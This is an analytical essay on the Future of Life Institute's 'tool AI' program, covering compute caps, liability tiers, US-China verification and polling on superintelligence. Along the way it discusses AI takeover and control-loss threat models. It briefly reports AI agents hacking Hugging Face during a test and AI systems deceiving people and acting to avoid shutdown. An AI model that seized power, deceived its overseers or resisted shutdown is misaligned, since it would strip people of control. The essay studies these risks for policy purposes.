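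In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will acquire substantial power and asks whether this would disempower humans. It might not, because power includes things like money and useful technology, and an economy can produce more of both. People could become much richer and more capable than they are now even if AI systems held most of the power. But they would keep what they had only as long as the systems let them, which is a large part of what Aguirre objects to. He accepts that a superhuman AI might treat people well but says the future would still belong to it.

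*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* raises a doubt about the adversarial argument. Classic analyses of AI risk assume that an AI could take over the world easily and in many ways. If a takeover attempt could fail, the AI's choice is much more complicated, because it might do better by cooperating. This is a good reason to be less confident in the argument when it is applied to systems only somewhat more capable than people. The objection doesn't apply to the case of the slow executive, whose staff never planned a takeover.

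Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer, argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the fundamental problem is the power that superintelligence will confer, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He thinks it matters less whether a rogue AI gets out of control, and that many people mistakenly dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible.

Nielsen's view is also a reason for caution, but it is awkward for FLI because a government that thinks superintelligence confers power has a selfish reason to hurry, whereas one that thinks it absorbs power has a selfish reason to stop. Nielsen's worry also applies to powerful tools, as Aguirre partly concedes in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. A malicious person today would struggle to hire a team of chemists to make a new weapon, but a capable, obedient AI could take the team's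 place. Aguirre wants strong restrictions on which systems developers release for anyone to modify, because users can generally remove the safeguards.

### Four races

Racing makes the control problem worse because caution takes time. A developer that stops to test a model falls behind, and so does a customer that keeps people involved in every decision. Governments have the same problem and also fear that a rival will gain a decisive military advantage. Aguirre expects major powers to act before that happens. He describes an American race with China as a contest over which nation superintelligence "gets first". Winning would only determine who introduces an uncontrollable power into the world. Many people inside the companies seem to want a way out of the race. The Future of Life Institute told subscribers in August 2026 that more than 1,000 employees had asked for the option of a slowdown.

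Aguirre has since extended the idea to products that already exist. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast in May 2026, he discussed four races, for attention, attachment, automation and superintelligence. Companies that compete for attention want as much of each user's time as possible, and in *Keep the Future Human* Aguirre expects them to generate material tailored to be compulsive for each person. Those that compete for attachment sell AI as a friend or partner. Those that compete for automation want a share of the world's economic output, which he puts at $100 trillion a year, by replacing the people who now produce it, while the race for superintelligence is for power.

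In all four races, companies gain by replacing people with machines, and a company that holds back may lose its customers to one that doesn't. But only the race for superintelligence is self-defeating in Aguirre's sense. A company that wins the race for attention gets the advertising revenue it wanted while its users bear the harm, so appealing to its own interests won't persuade it not to compete.

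Tool AI would not end the other three races either. An addictive feed can run on a narrow system with almost no autonomy. Aguirre lists manipulation as a significant threat from AI that stays within his limits, and he says that even without AGI "huge labor displacement is still probable over a period of years". In response, he suggests a basic income or a universal share of assets, and a cultural shift towards valuing work that is hard to automate. "Tools, not replacements" is a misleading summary of his position, since he expects tools to replace many people too.

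### What tools can deliver

FLI's most politically useful claim is that people can have the benefits of AI without superintelligence. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that tool AI can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants". He makes three main arguments. The first is that people have barely begun to use the systems they already have. The second is that many of the best systems, such as those that recognise speech or make scientific predictions, are narrow and already superhuman at their particular jobs. The third is that experts with better tools can do the work that others want to give to digital experts. For example, he says nuclear physics can advance without an artificial physicist, because there are plenty of human physicists who could use the tools.

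In *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, FLI's Javorsky applies this to medicine. She asks whether a lack of intelligence is what holds a problem back. If it is, she asks whether current AI can solve the problem. If it isn't, she asks what the obstacle is. For cancer, she argues that the complexity of biology, poor data and bad incentives are bigger obstacles than a shortage of intelligence. She recommends using AI to develop drugs, improve clinical trials and cut medical bureaucracy. Her argument seems right about the later stages of the work, because even a superintelligence could not quickly find out whether a drug prevents relapse over ten years.

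Mathematics is a harder test for FLI, because progress there is limited almost entirely by intelligence. A mathematician doesn't need patients, laboratories or a regulator's approval. General-purpose models did extraordinarily well at mathematics in 2026. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #74*, from around the start of June, reported that an AI model had solved a well-known 80-year-old problem. By December AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The world already had mathematicians, just as it had nuclear physicists, but they had not managed to solve these problems.

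General-purpose models also did strong diagnostic work. None of this required superintelligence as FLI defines it, since these systems did not outperform all humans in most mental work. So the claim behind the 2025 Statement, that people don't need superintelligence, has held up well, though Aguirre's stronger claim that they don't need anything close to full AGI has held up less well.

It is not obvious whether the mathematical models count as tools. They are general and have expert intelligence, at least in mathematics, so the answer depends on their autonomy. A model that writes a proof takes no action in the world. People choose the problem, and they or a proof-checking program can verify every line without trusting the model. But under Aguirre's test a system also counts as autonomous if someone could *easily make it* act independently, and companies sell models of this kind as agents.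 The model therefore fails the test, even though this use passes. The same is true of a diagnostic system whose recommendations a doctor reviews.

FLI has to choose whether to define tool AI by how a model is used or by the model itself. If it judges the use, it can count the mathematics and the diagnoses among the benefits of tool AI, but almost any frontier model becomes a tool as long as somebody supervises it, and companies could carry on much as they do now. If it judges the model, the rule would constrain companies, but it would have held back the systems that produced these results. Perhaps specialised systems would have produced them a few years later, but this is difficult to know because the companies put most of their money into general ones.

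The lost benefits would also vary widely by field. If AI development stopped at today's models, mathematics might lose a lot and cancer patients less, at least while trials and data are the main limits on new treatments.

Aguirre sketches a world of tool AI only briefly. The Foresight Institute, a California nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, tried to imagine one in more detail in 2025. It paired its tool AI scenario with one about d/acc, or defensive acceleration, the idea that society should build and spread protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. The idea is associated with Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The writers interviewed experts and revised both scenarios after several rounds of comments. They say that each scenario is plausible only under specific conditions, that it is meant to start a discussion, and that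 the experts who helped do not necessarily endorse it. These caveats seriously limit the tool AI scenario's value as evidence. The main doubt about tool AI is whether the necessary conditions could ever hold, and a scenario that assumes them can't settle that.

### Why tools turn into agents

The case for tools depends most obviously on tools remaining tools. Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that owners will turn them into agents because agents are worth more, and developments since then have supported his argument. *AI 157 Burn the Boats*, a newsletter from February 2026, reported that in tests by the nonprofit METR, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed about half of software tasks that would take a human expert 14.5 hours. The equivalent figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was 6.5 hours. Both figures are very noisy, but the newsletter estimated that these task lengths were doubling every three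 to four months or faster.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, described the underlying difficulty in 1993. In a passage that the Museum of Synthetic Voices quotes, he wrote that any rules strict enough to control a machine would make it clearly less able than machines without them. Customers would then tend to buy the less restricted product.

FLI's best reply is a proposal to make autonomous AI more expensive for developers. The launch text for *A Better Path for AI*, reproduced by the blog Donline (2026), describes an "autonomy-responsibility framework" that gives companies market incentives to build controllable tools instead of autonomous agents. In Aguirre's earlier version, developers of systems that combine all three dangerous properties would be strictly liable for harm, even if they had taken care, while developers of more limited systems would get some legal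 protection. An agent could still be more productive than a tool, but its developer would have to pay for the harm it caused.

This reply implies that agents would win in the market as it is. The same launch text calls tool AI "economically competitive", but if it were competitive without help, nobody would need to design incentives for it. Liability could still work well for products, since a hospital or bank might prefer a tool if the agent came with a large insurance bill. It would work much less well for agents that companies use internally to do AI research, which are the agents most likely to lead to superintelligence. Those agents have no customers who could sue, and they might not cause harm until much later.

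### Drawing the line

A law also has to define what it forbids, and experts do not agree on what AGI is. The organisation Globaia has collected definitions from people who work on AGI, and the four it gives differ considerably. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Peter Voss, who claims to have helped coin the term, requires only that a computer match the mental abilities of a smart, well-educated person. A popular textbook describes AGI, without reference to jobs, as a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment.

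The term "tool" is no clearer. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) distinguishes automation tools from collaboration tools. Automation tools, such as cash machines, dishwashers and automatic gearboxes, replace human expertise at one job and work without oversight, while collaboration tools work with an expert. Developers could design an AI for radiology either way, and both versions would probably be tools under Aguirre's three tests. The distinction captures what most people mean by "tools, not replacements" much better than autonomy, generality and intelligence do, but it depends on the design of a product and the job it is part of, so a legislator can't apply it by examining the model alone.

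A regulator could check the five conditions in *Control Inversion* one at a time, which may make them look like a better test. But a strict regulator would have to reject ordinary chatbots, because one of the conditions is comprehensibility and, by Aguirre's own account, nobody really understands the inner workings of today's models. His answer in *Keep the Future Human* is to allow opaque components inside a larger system that people can monitor, provided that no component is close to AGI. Engineers build plenty of safe machines from parts they don't fully understand, but someone would still have to decide how close to AGI a component can be.

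FLI's better answer is to avoid relying on a single dividing line. According to the launch text on Donline, *A Better Path for AI* includes a tiered system in which oversight increases with capability and risk. It combines this with limits on computing power, which officials can measure even when they cannot define intelligence. Laws often work this way. Speed limits, for example, are useful even though nobody can say exactly what speed is dangerous on a given road. The comparison fails for the most capable models, however, because a driver who goes slightly too fast can slow down, while a developer may not find out what a model can do until after training it.

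### Rivals

Even if one country draws the line and enforces it, another might not. *A path to human autonomy* quotes Vinge's version of this objection, that the advantages of automation are so compelling that a law against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". *Against racing to AGI* quotes a view it opposes, that a race between the free world and authoritarian powers will decide whether the free world survives.

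Aguirre's direct answer is that the rival would also lose control, and so gain nothing. That is a good answer about superintelligence, if the rival believes it, but it applies much less to the stage just before, when AI is extremely valuable and people can still mostly control it. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that if AI can do most kinds of work, a country's economic power will depend heavily on how much AI it can run, even if no country becomes dominant. A government could agree with everything in *Control Inversion* and still want to get as close to superintelligence as it can without losing control, and to get there before everyone else.

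The argument therefore needs an agreement that countries can check. The most detailed recent proposal is Plan A, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues published in July 2026. They want an international deal that slows the development of superintelligence rather than banning it. Kokotajlo's co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios for *First look* (2026) that the deal would spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how the United States and China would check on each other. Both would put their AI chips in declared data centres with monitoring equipment. Auditors would check the equipment for tampering, and others stationed in the chip factories would track where new chips went. The United States could then be confident that it could audit at least 98.5% of China's chips, and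 China would have similar knowledge of American ones.

If a country had ten million chips, it could still hide the other 1.5%, or 150,000. For comparison, Clark described software that Meta built to train models on more than 100,000. But a secret project of that size would compete against data centres with far more computing power, so it probably wouldn't get ahead quickly. A more basic problem is that both governments must first want the deal. Plan A shows that they would not have to trust each other very much, which is a better reply to the objection than telling a rival that victory is worthless.

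### The cost of waiting

The remaining objection is that waiting would harm people who are ill now. If superintelligence could cure cancer, anyone who delays it is "essentially letting people die", in the Center for Humane Technology's summary of the argument. Javorsky, who lost a parent to cancer, replied on the center's podcast that companies are using a false promise to justify a dangerous race. This reply weakens the objection but does not remove it. Aguirre concedes the point in *Keep the Future Human*, writing that it will take longer to cure all diseases and calling this "a real cost."

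He thinks waiting is justified because rushing could be a much worse mistake. If people wait unnecessarily, "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards" later, but if they rush and get it wrong, humanity may have no future. However, about 60 million people die each year, and those who die during the wait would get none of the rewards.

If superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would lead to 60 million deaths, or 0.75% of the roughly 8 billion people alive. If we count only people alive today and treat all deaths as equally bad, that delay is worth it when it reduces the chance that superintelligence kills everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to reduce it by about 7.5 points. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, which is closer to what Javorsky's argument implies, a ten-year delay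 would need to reduce the risk by only 0.75 points. Someone who thinks the risk is around 10% could easily accept that delay, but not someone who thinks it is one in a thousand.

A slower path might still bring great wealth. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an 80,000 Hours Podcast episode about Plan A, write that even the plan's slowdown would involve economic growth "roughly doubling every year". In the same projection, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. FLI could use the growth figure to argue that people would lose little by waiting, but it would have trouble calling a future with so little paid work pro-human.

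All of this assumes that people use the extra time to reduce the risk. If nobody learned how to control advanced AI during the delay, the delay would lead to just as many deaths and achieve very little. Aguirre proposes that the US government spend the time on an "Apollo project" for controllable and secure AI. It would pay for security mechanisms built into chips, methods of proving that an AI system has a working off-switch, and rewriting much of the country's software to make it verifiably secure.

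## What rules would put the program into effect?

An Apollo project would pay for research, but it would not stop anyone from building superintelligence in the meantime. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes four measures to prevent that: accounting for the computing power that goes into AI, legal caps on that power, strict liability for the most dangerous systems, and safety rules that get stricter as a system gains autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would have governments prohibit some things, mainly a runaway to superintelligence, and only manage others, such as today's powerful general models. A prohibition needs precise definitions and practical checks. It also has to be international, because a company can usually escape a national ban by moving.

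Two of the measures rely on computing power because it is much easier to police than software, which anyone can copy for almost nothing and send across a border. AI chips are expensive and come from very few firms. ASML alone makes the machines that etch them, and TSMC manufactures the vast majority of the chips. Aguirre compares large amounts of computation to enriched uranium.

### Counting operations

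The rules would measure computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A standards body, in the United States probably the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would first write rules for counting FLOP. Developers would then report to a regulator any model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train or that runs at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At first, they would submit good-faith estimates every quarter. Eventually, each output of a model would carry a cryptographically certified FLOP total.

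Aguirre counts every computation that could have changed the output, including training, fine-tuning, data preparation and the computation behind any other AI system that produced some of the data. If a company trains a small model on a large one's answers, a technique called distillation, the small model's total includes the large one's training. Trial models that people looked at and threw away don't count.

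Whoever holds the hardware would separately report how much computation it had done, so a regulator could compare the two reports to catch a false one. Later, the chips would generate these reports. Aguirre wants to use security features like those that lock a stolen phone. Each chip has a secret key for signing messages, which can also help show where the chip is. If it returns a signed reply within a thousandth of a second, it must be within 150 kilometres of the sender, since light cannot make a longer round trip in that time. Manufacturers could also make chips connect only to other chips on an approved list, or stop after a certain number of operations unless a remote "governor" renews their permission. By default, the governor would be the company that sold the chips.

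### The two caps

Aguirre would cap the total computation behind any AI output at 10²⁷ FLOP and a system's running speed at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Training would normally account for most of the total. Both caps are starting values that governments could adjust. When he wrote, in March 2025, no developer had trained a model with as much as 10²⁷ FLOP.

The total for a training run is the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times the number of seconds. Aguirre's footnotes put Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. So 100,000 of them manage 10²⁰ per second, and they reach 10²⁷ after 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they average 40% of full speed, the same run takes 289 days. On that assumption, training times look like this:

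| H100 chips | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |

A training run at the cap is therefore a huge industrial project that would be hard to hide, while one at the reporting threshold needs only about 1,000 chips, given enough time.

The count of operations depends on the precision of the chips' arithmetic. With 16-bit numbers, which the H100 figure is based on, Nvidia's newer B200 is a little over twice as fast as the H100. Aguirre treats it as ten times as fast, but it gets near that only with four-bit numbers, which are much less precise. His definitions don't specify a precision, so the standards body would have to decide how many low-precision operations equal one high-precision operation.

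The speed cap of 10²⁰ operations per second would still allow a system to run a million copies of a large model, each writing much faster than a person can talk. A model that uses 500 billion parameters to produce each token (a word or part of a word) needs about two operations per parameter, or 10¹² per token, so the system could produce 100 million tokens per second. Aguirre's minimum for superintelligence was a large number of well-coordinated AGIs running at 100 times human speed. The speed cap would allow something not far from that, so the training cap has to prevent the individual copies from being AGIs.

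Aguirre proposes that the US executive branch first ask companies to stop any run that might exceed the training cap. Within about a year, an agency would require developers to register every run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and chip makers would have to add the controls. Any tightly connected cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second would then need regular permission from its governor. If a company tried to exceed the cap, the governor could withhold permission and the chips would stop working. Aguirre is less specific about punishment, relying on ordinary legal restrictions and the chip makers' terms of use without proposing a particular fine or sentence. Chips already in use could get some of the controls through software updates, though he says robust controls would require new hardware.

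### What happened to the training cap

Aguirre's training cap would have stopped very little in 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first, as backslashN noted on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

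Anthropic's largest models may have used more compute. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov uses a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for Claude Fable 5 and guesses that a bigger model, whose training Anthropic has put off until January 2027, would take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. If so, the cap would start to limit Anthropic in 2027. Aguirre's method of counting would give higher totals for any model that learned from a larger one. But a 10²⁶ model would still be under half the cap even if all of Nesov's figure for Fable 5 were added to its total.

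A fixed cap weakens as training methods improve. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a developer who stayed at 10²⁷ for five years could eventually match the performance that would have required almost 10²⁹ at the start. To hold capability steady, governments would have to lower the cap to 4 × 10²⁶ after one year and to about 10²⁵ after five, when they would be policing clusters of 1,000 chips.

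Even so, a fixed compute cap would slow AI progress once developers reached it, because they could no longer combine better algorithms with bigger training runs. The size of the slowdown depends on which of the two contributes more to progress. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent improvement has come from better algorithms, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that progress may speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. A compute cap would do little to limit that source of progress.

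Aguirre foresaw the problem in a footnote, where he wrote that if the image-recognition trend also held for the most capable systems, a limit on computation "would not be a useful one for very long". In the main text he wrote that governments might have to tighten the caps or replace them with rules based on risk or capability. But he expected the difficulty to develop over "the next decade", and Kaplan's disclosure came 21 months after the essay.

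The reporting threshold has held up better. McCandlish said that regulators who look only at models above 10²⁶ FLOP will miss some capable ones, and that such a threshold had failed to cover an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. Since June 2026, according to IT之家, Anthropic has proposed 10²⁵ instead, which is the number Aguirre chose for reporting 15 months earlier. Lowering the *cap* to 10²⁵, however, would probably outlaw products that many people already use.

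Another option is to limit a result of training instead of the amount of computation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a developer with better algorithms would reach the limit sooner but could not go further. But it does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan thinks a complete system would have to make up for this kind of gap. Pachocki's limits would also be voluntary, which FLI has objected to since 2024.

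### Liability and safe harbours

Someone harmed by a product often has to show that a particular company was at fault. Aguirre thinks this would be too hard with advanced AI, because nobody understands the systems well and many companies contribute to each one. He therefore proposes strict liability for systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable. Liability would be *joint and several*, so all the companies responsible would be liable and would have to decide among themselves how to divide it. He notes that US law already applies strict liability to explosives and wild animals. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

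Under liability, the victims bring the case, so nobody has to detect a breach, and legislators can enact the rules quickly without first settling technical standards. But the law then applies mostly after the damage, and lawsuits take years. Aguirre would therefore let judges order a company to stop training or running a system that endangers the public.

A developer could face only ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or guaranteed to be controllable. An agency, or an auditor it had accredited, would approve the evidence. These exemptions, or safe harbours, would give tools their legal advantage over agents.

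One safe harbour now looks like a mistake. It would cover models below a certain amount of computation, and their developers would only have to submit credible estimates. Aguirre says this threshold should be at least ten times lower than the caps, so legislators could set it as high as 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of the Claude models of 2026 would then pass the training half of the test, however autonomous they were. Legislators could fix this by setting a much lower threshold or dropping the exemption.

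### Five tiers

Aguirre doesn't think liability is the right way to prevent very large harms, so he adds licensing, probably under a new agency. It has five risk tiers, RT-0 to RT-4:

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
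| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limits on risk, plus a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a developer's argument, with evidence, that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. Auditors would attack the model from outside, as a user could, and with access to its inner workings. National authorities in every country where people could use the model would have to approve the case, and a developer that failed to win approval would get no licence to release the model. Governments could lift the RT-4 prohibition only by international agreement.

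AlphaFold would be in RT-1 and a question-answering system built on OpenAI's o3 in RT-2. A coding agent could be in RT-2 or RT-3, depending on whether the regulator considers it general. In RT-2 the developer only has to register before training, while in RT-3 it needs permission. But a developer often can't tell before training how autonomous or intelligent a model will be. Computation is the only trigger it can reliably calculate in advance.

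There is also no tier for superintelligence. If a developer could build a superintelligence with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would fall into RT-3, and the developer could legally build it after convincing the authorities that it was safe. The 2025 Statement would prohibit the same system until there was a scientific consensus and public support. In early 2025 it was fairly reasonable to assume that superintelligence would take more than 10²⁷ FLOP, but Anthropic's figures make that assumption harder to rely on.

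### What FLI asked for in September 2026

FLI's demands had changed considerably by the autumn of 2026. On 24 September, after a week of speeches about AI at the United Nations, Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, called on every country to do four things immediately:

- license AI companies, which would have to guarantee that their systems are safe and controllable both before development and before release;
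- make the companies liable for harm, and their executives criminally liable if it is significant;
- halt the development of the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement";
- exclude companies from the market if they can't meet basic safety requirements.

Four days later, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) asked countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until researchers have made it safe. It also called for more investment in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China, and warned governments not to give the companies a "liability shield" in return for accepting inspectors. Aguirre's safe harbours stop short of such a shield, because a company that qualified could still be sued for negligence.

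Neither statement mentions a compute cap. Licensing and liability had both appeared in Future of Life Institute (FLI) documents from 2023. *Policymaking In The Pause*, published that April, recommended liability for AI-caused harm and regulation of access to computing power, and FLI's October letter with Encode Justice was titled *AI Licensing for a Better Future*. Recursive self-improvement gained the most prominence. The 2025 essay mentions a ban on systems that improve themselves autonomously in a footnote listing things it would be wise to forbid. By September 2026, it was the one capability that both statements named. This change makes sense if better algorithms, which AI increasingly develops, now matter more than bigger training runs.

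The September demands are also harsher than the 2025 essay. The essay would have required permission before training only for systems in the top tiers, and executives would have risked prosecution only for serious misconduct. The demands have no tiers and do not make wrongdoing a condition for prosecuting executives. They are short press statements, and a legislature would presumably restore such conditions. But the demands also omit the essay's safe harbours, which leaves companies with less to gain from building tools.

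Countries without large AI companies can exclude companies from their markets on their own, whereas the essay's plan depended on the United States and the few countries that make advanced chips acting first. However, in the same essay Aguirre criticised the European Union's AI Act because it could keep a dangerous system out of Europe but not prevent its development. Market exclusion has the same weakness. It would change what companies build only if access to the participating countries' markets were worth more to them than the forbidden product.

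FLI has since begun to turn the list into legislation. Its *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal by Hamza Chaudhry dated 4 December 2026, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys AI systems that could enable cyberattacks, help build chemical or biological weapons, or evade human control. It would ban the most dangerous systems. If "uses" includes use by a company's own staff, the law would also apply to the agents that laboratories run internally to do AI research, which lawsuits by customers would not cover.

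### Enforcing a prohibition

A ban on superintelligence has to apply before anyone builds it, but FLI defines superintelligence by what it can do, which nobody can measure until it exists. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has objected that the 2025 Statement cannot be turned into policy at all. Aguirre proposed using computation as a substitute measure, which has the drawbacks described above. A halt to recursive self-improvement avoids the problem by prohibiting an activity instead, but it would have to specify which uses of AI in AI development are banned. A programmer who accepts a coding assistant's suggestion while working on an AI model is already using AI to build AI, and almost nobody wants to forbid that.

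The companies have begun to produce measurements that could help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of a laboratory's research AI performs, how well people oversee the laboratory's agents, and how the laboratory divides its computing power. A government could in principle limit AI's share of the research. It would first have to decide what to count, because AI might write nearly all of a laboratory's code while people still choose every experiment.

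Automated research is harder to detect than a large training run because it can use the same chips as a company's ordinary work. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside researchers got unusually good access to the company to judge how much AI was speeding up its research. They could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Government inspectors could avoid this problem if they had a legal right to see and keep everything. But METR also reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and inspectors would still face that difficulty. Meters on chips won't settle such questions, so a halt would need skilled people inside the laboratories. Brakel called the companies' offer of on-site inspectors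 an excellent first step.

To bring in China, Aguirre relies first on self-interest and then on chip controls. The Chinese and American governments would each have to decide that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. The United States would announce its own pause and say that it might end the pause if other countries did not follow. Then the two countries, and any others that can make advanced chips, would negotiate a treaty and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Chips would send data on their use directly to the agency, which could propose lowering the limits as algorithms improved. Countries that joined would get technical help, while those that refused would face export controls on chips.

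This plan gets harder to enforce as training requires less computing power, and so does Plan A, the slowdown agreement that Kokotajlo and his colleagues proposed. backslashN points out that Plan A would let everyone share new algorithms because inspectors would be watching all the clusters big enough to use them. If the 150,000 chips that China might hide under Plan A were as fast as H100s and ran in one place at 40% of full speed, they could complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in 19 days. Even 10,000 hidden chips could do it in under ten months. Nesov is less worried, because the most dangerous abilities may still require much larger runs. Both views could be right for a while, but Nesov's argument weakens each time training methods improve.

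Diplomacy is at an early stage. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither step commits them to any limit. Researchers from both countries are studying how each could check the other's promises, and *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification would let the governments cooperate on more of the risks that cross borders. Brakel's request for investment in hardware fits this stage because the equipment would take years to develop, and the two sides could agree on its design before they agree on a limit.

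Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case. Aguirre would not exempt them from the safety rules, and his tiers would come close to banning the open release of powerful models. A developer would need approval in every country where people could use an RT-2 model, which for a free download means everywhere, and no one can reliably build a permanent kill switch into a file that its owner can edit. But these rules bind only developers that some government is willing to regulate, and they can't recall copies people already have. The speed cap doesn't help much either, because someone running a downloaded model on a few dozen chips is far below the level any governor would monitor.

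## What do the institute's polls show?

Legislators would need voters to accept any of these rules, and the 2025 Statement makes public buy-in a condition for lifting the ban. FLI released national polls with both the Statement and the Pro-Human Declaration. The polls show that most Americans want developers to hold off on superhuman AI at least until it is shown to be safe. They don't show whether Americans would choose tool AI instead, because FLI did not offer that choice.

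### The poll behind the Statement

The consultancy Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults for FLI between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It reached them online, by text message and through a panel, weighted the answers to match the national population, and reported a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read descriptions of two kinds of AI. "Expert-level AI" pursues complex goals independently and performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. "Superhuman AI" significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks. Respondents then said how each should be developed:

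| Answer | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only after confirmation that it is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| A middle group that Bryson Gillette calls "ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business processes | 12% | 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |

The remaining 4% or so gave none of these answers. The details come from *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, an article in Transformer, a news site whose publisher receives donations from FLI. The figures for normal business processes are the pro-development total minus the 5%.

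FLI's headline figure of 64% is the sum of the first two answers on superhuman AI. It fairly measures how many people oppose building it now. But the 34% who gave one answer more or less share the Statement's position, while the 30% who gave the other would presumably keep the ban even after scientists agreed the work was safe.

Max Tegmark described the result much less carefully. In the press release for the Statement, Hardin quotes him as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% who want it as quickly as possible from 100%, which would count everyone who was undecided or happy with normal business processes as an opponent of racing. FLI also says that only 5% support the status quo. Bryson Gillette puts 16% in the group that accepts "continued development under current conditions", still a small minority, but about three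 times FLI's figure.

The poll also tested several ways of regulating advanced AI, and respondents could support more than one. "Slow, heavily regulated" development got 73%, and an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe got 64%. Respondents also liked the idea of regulating AI like medicines. Regulation "like software" was more popular than the pause, even though ordinary software is regulated much more lightly than medicines. Many people must have supported both strict and fairly light approaches, so it is risky to treat support for any one of them as a considered preference.

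### How the wording could have affected the answers

Few people have a settled view of superintelligence, so a pollster's description can strongly influence their answers. Bryson Gillette described superhuman AI as able to make scientific discoveries and solve old mathematical problems, but also to do strategic planning that could "outmaneuver human organizations", for example in a military campaign. It also told respondents that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take "months or even weeks", that proponents expect enormous benefits, and that critics warn of extreme risks. The description is reasonably balanced, though somewhat frightening.

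The description is also stricter than the one in FLI's press release, which requires superintelligence to beat people only at *most* mental tasks. A machine like that falls between the two in the poll, so if Bryson Gillette had asked about it, the share who wanted to hold it back would probably have been between 57% and 64%. The difference therefore doesn't matter much.

Respondents also rated reasons for and against building superhuman AI, and the two sides came out almost level. Solving all major scientific challenges was rated a good reason to build it by 67%, while 66% rated possible human extinction a good reason not to. Competition with other countries was a good reason to build it for 59%, but the poll had no question on whether respondents would still hold back if China went ahead.

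Bryson Gillette found that 72% of people with high scores on its AI knowledge quiz opposed building superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those with low scores. The quiz gave points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so someone who has read a lot of warnings about AI would do well on it. The gap therefore may not mean that support for FLI's position will grow as people learn more. However, people who described themselves as advanced or expert and people who work in technology were overrepresented among those who wanted development to continue.

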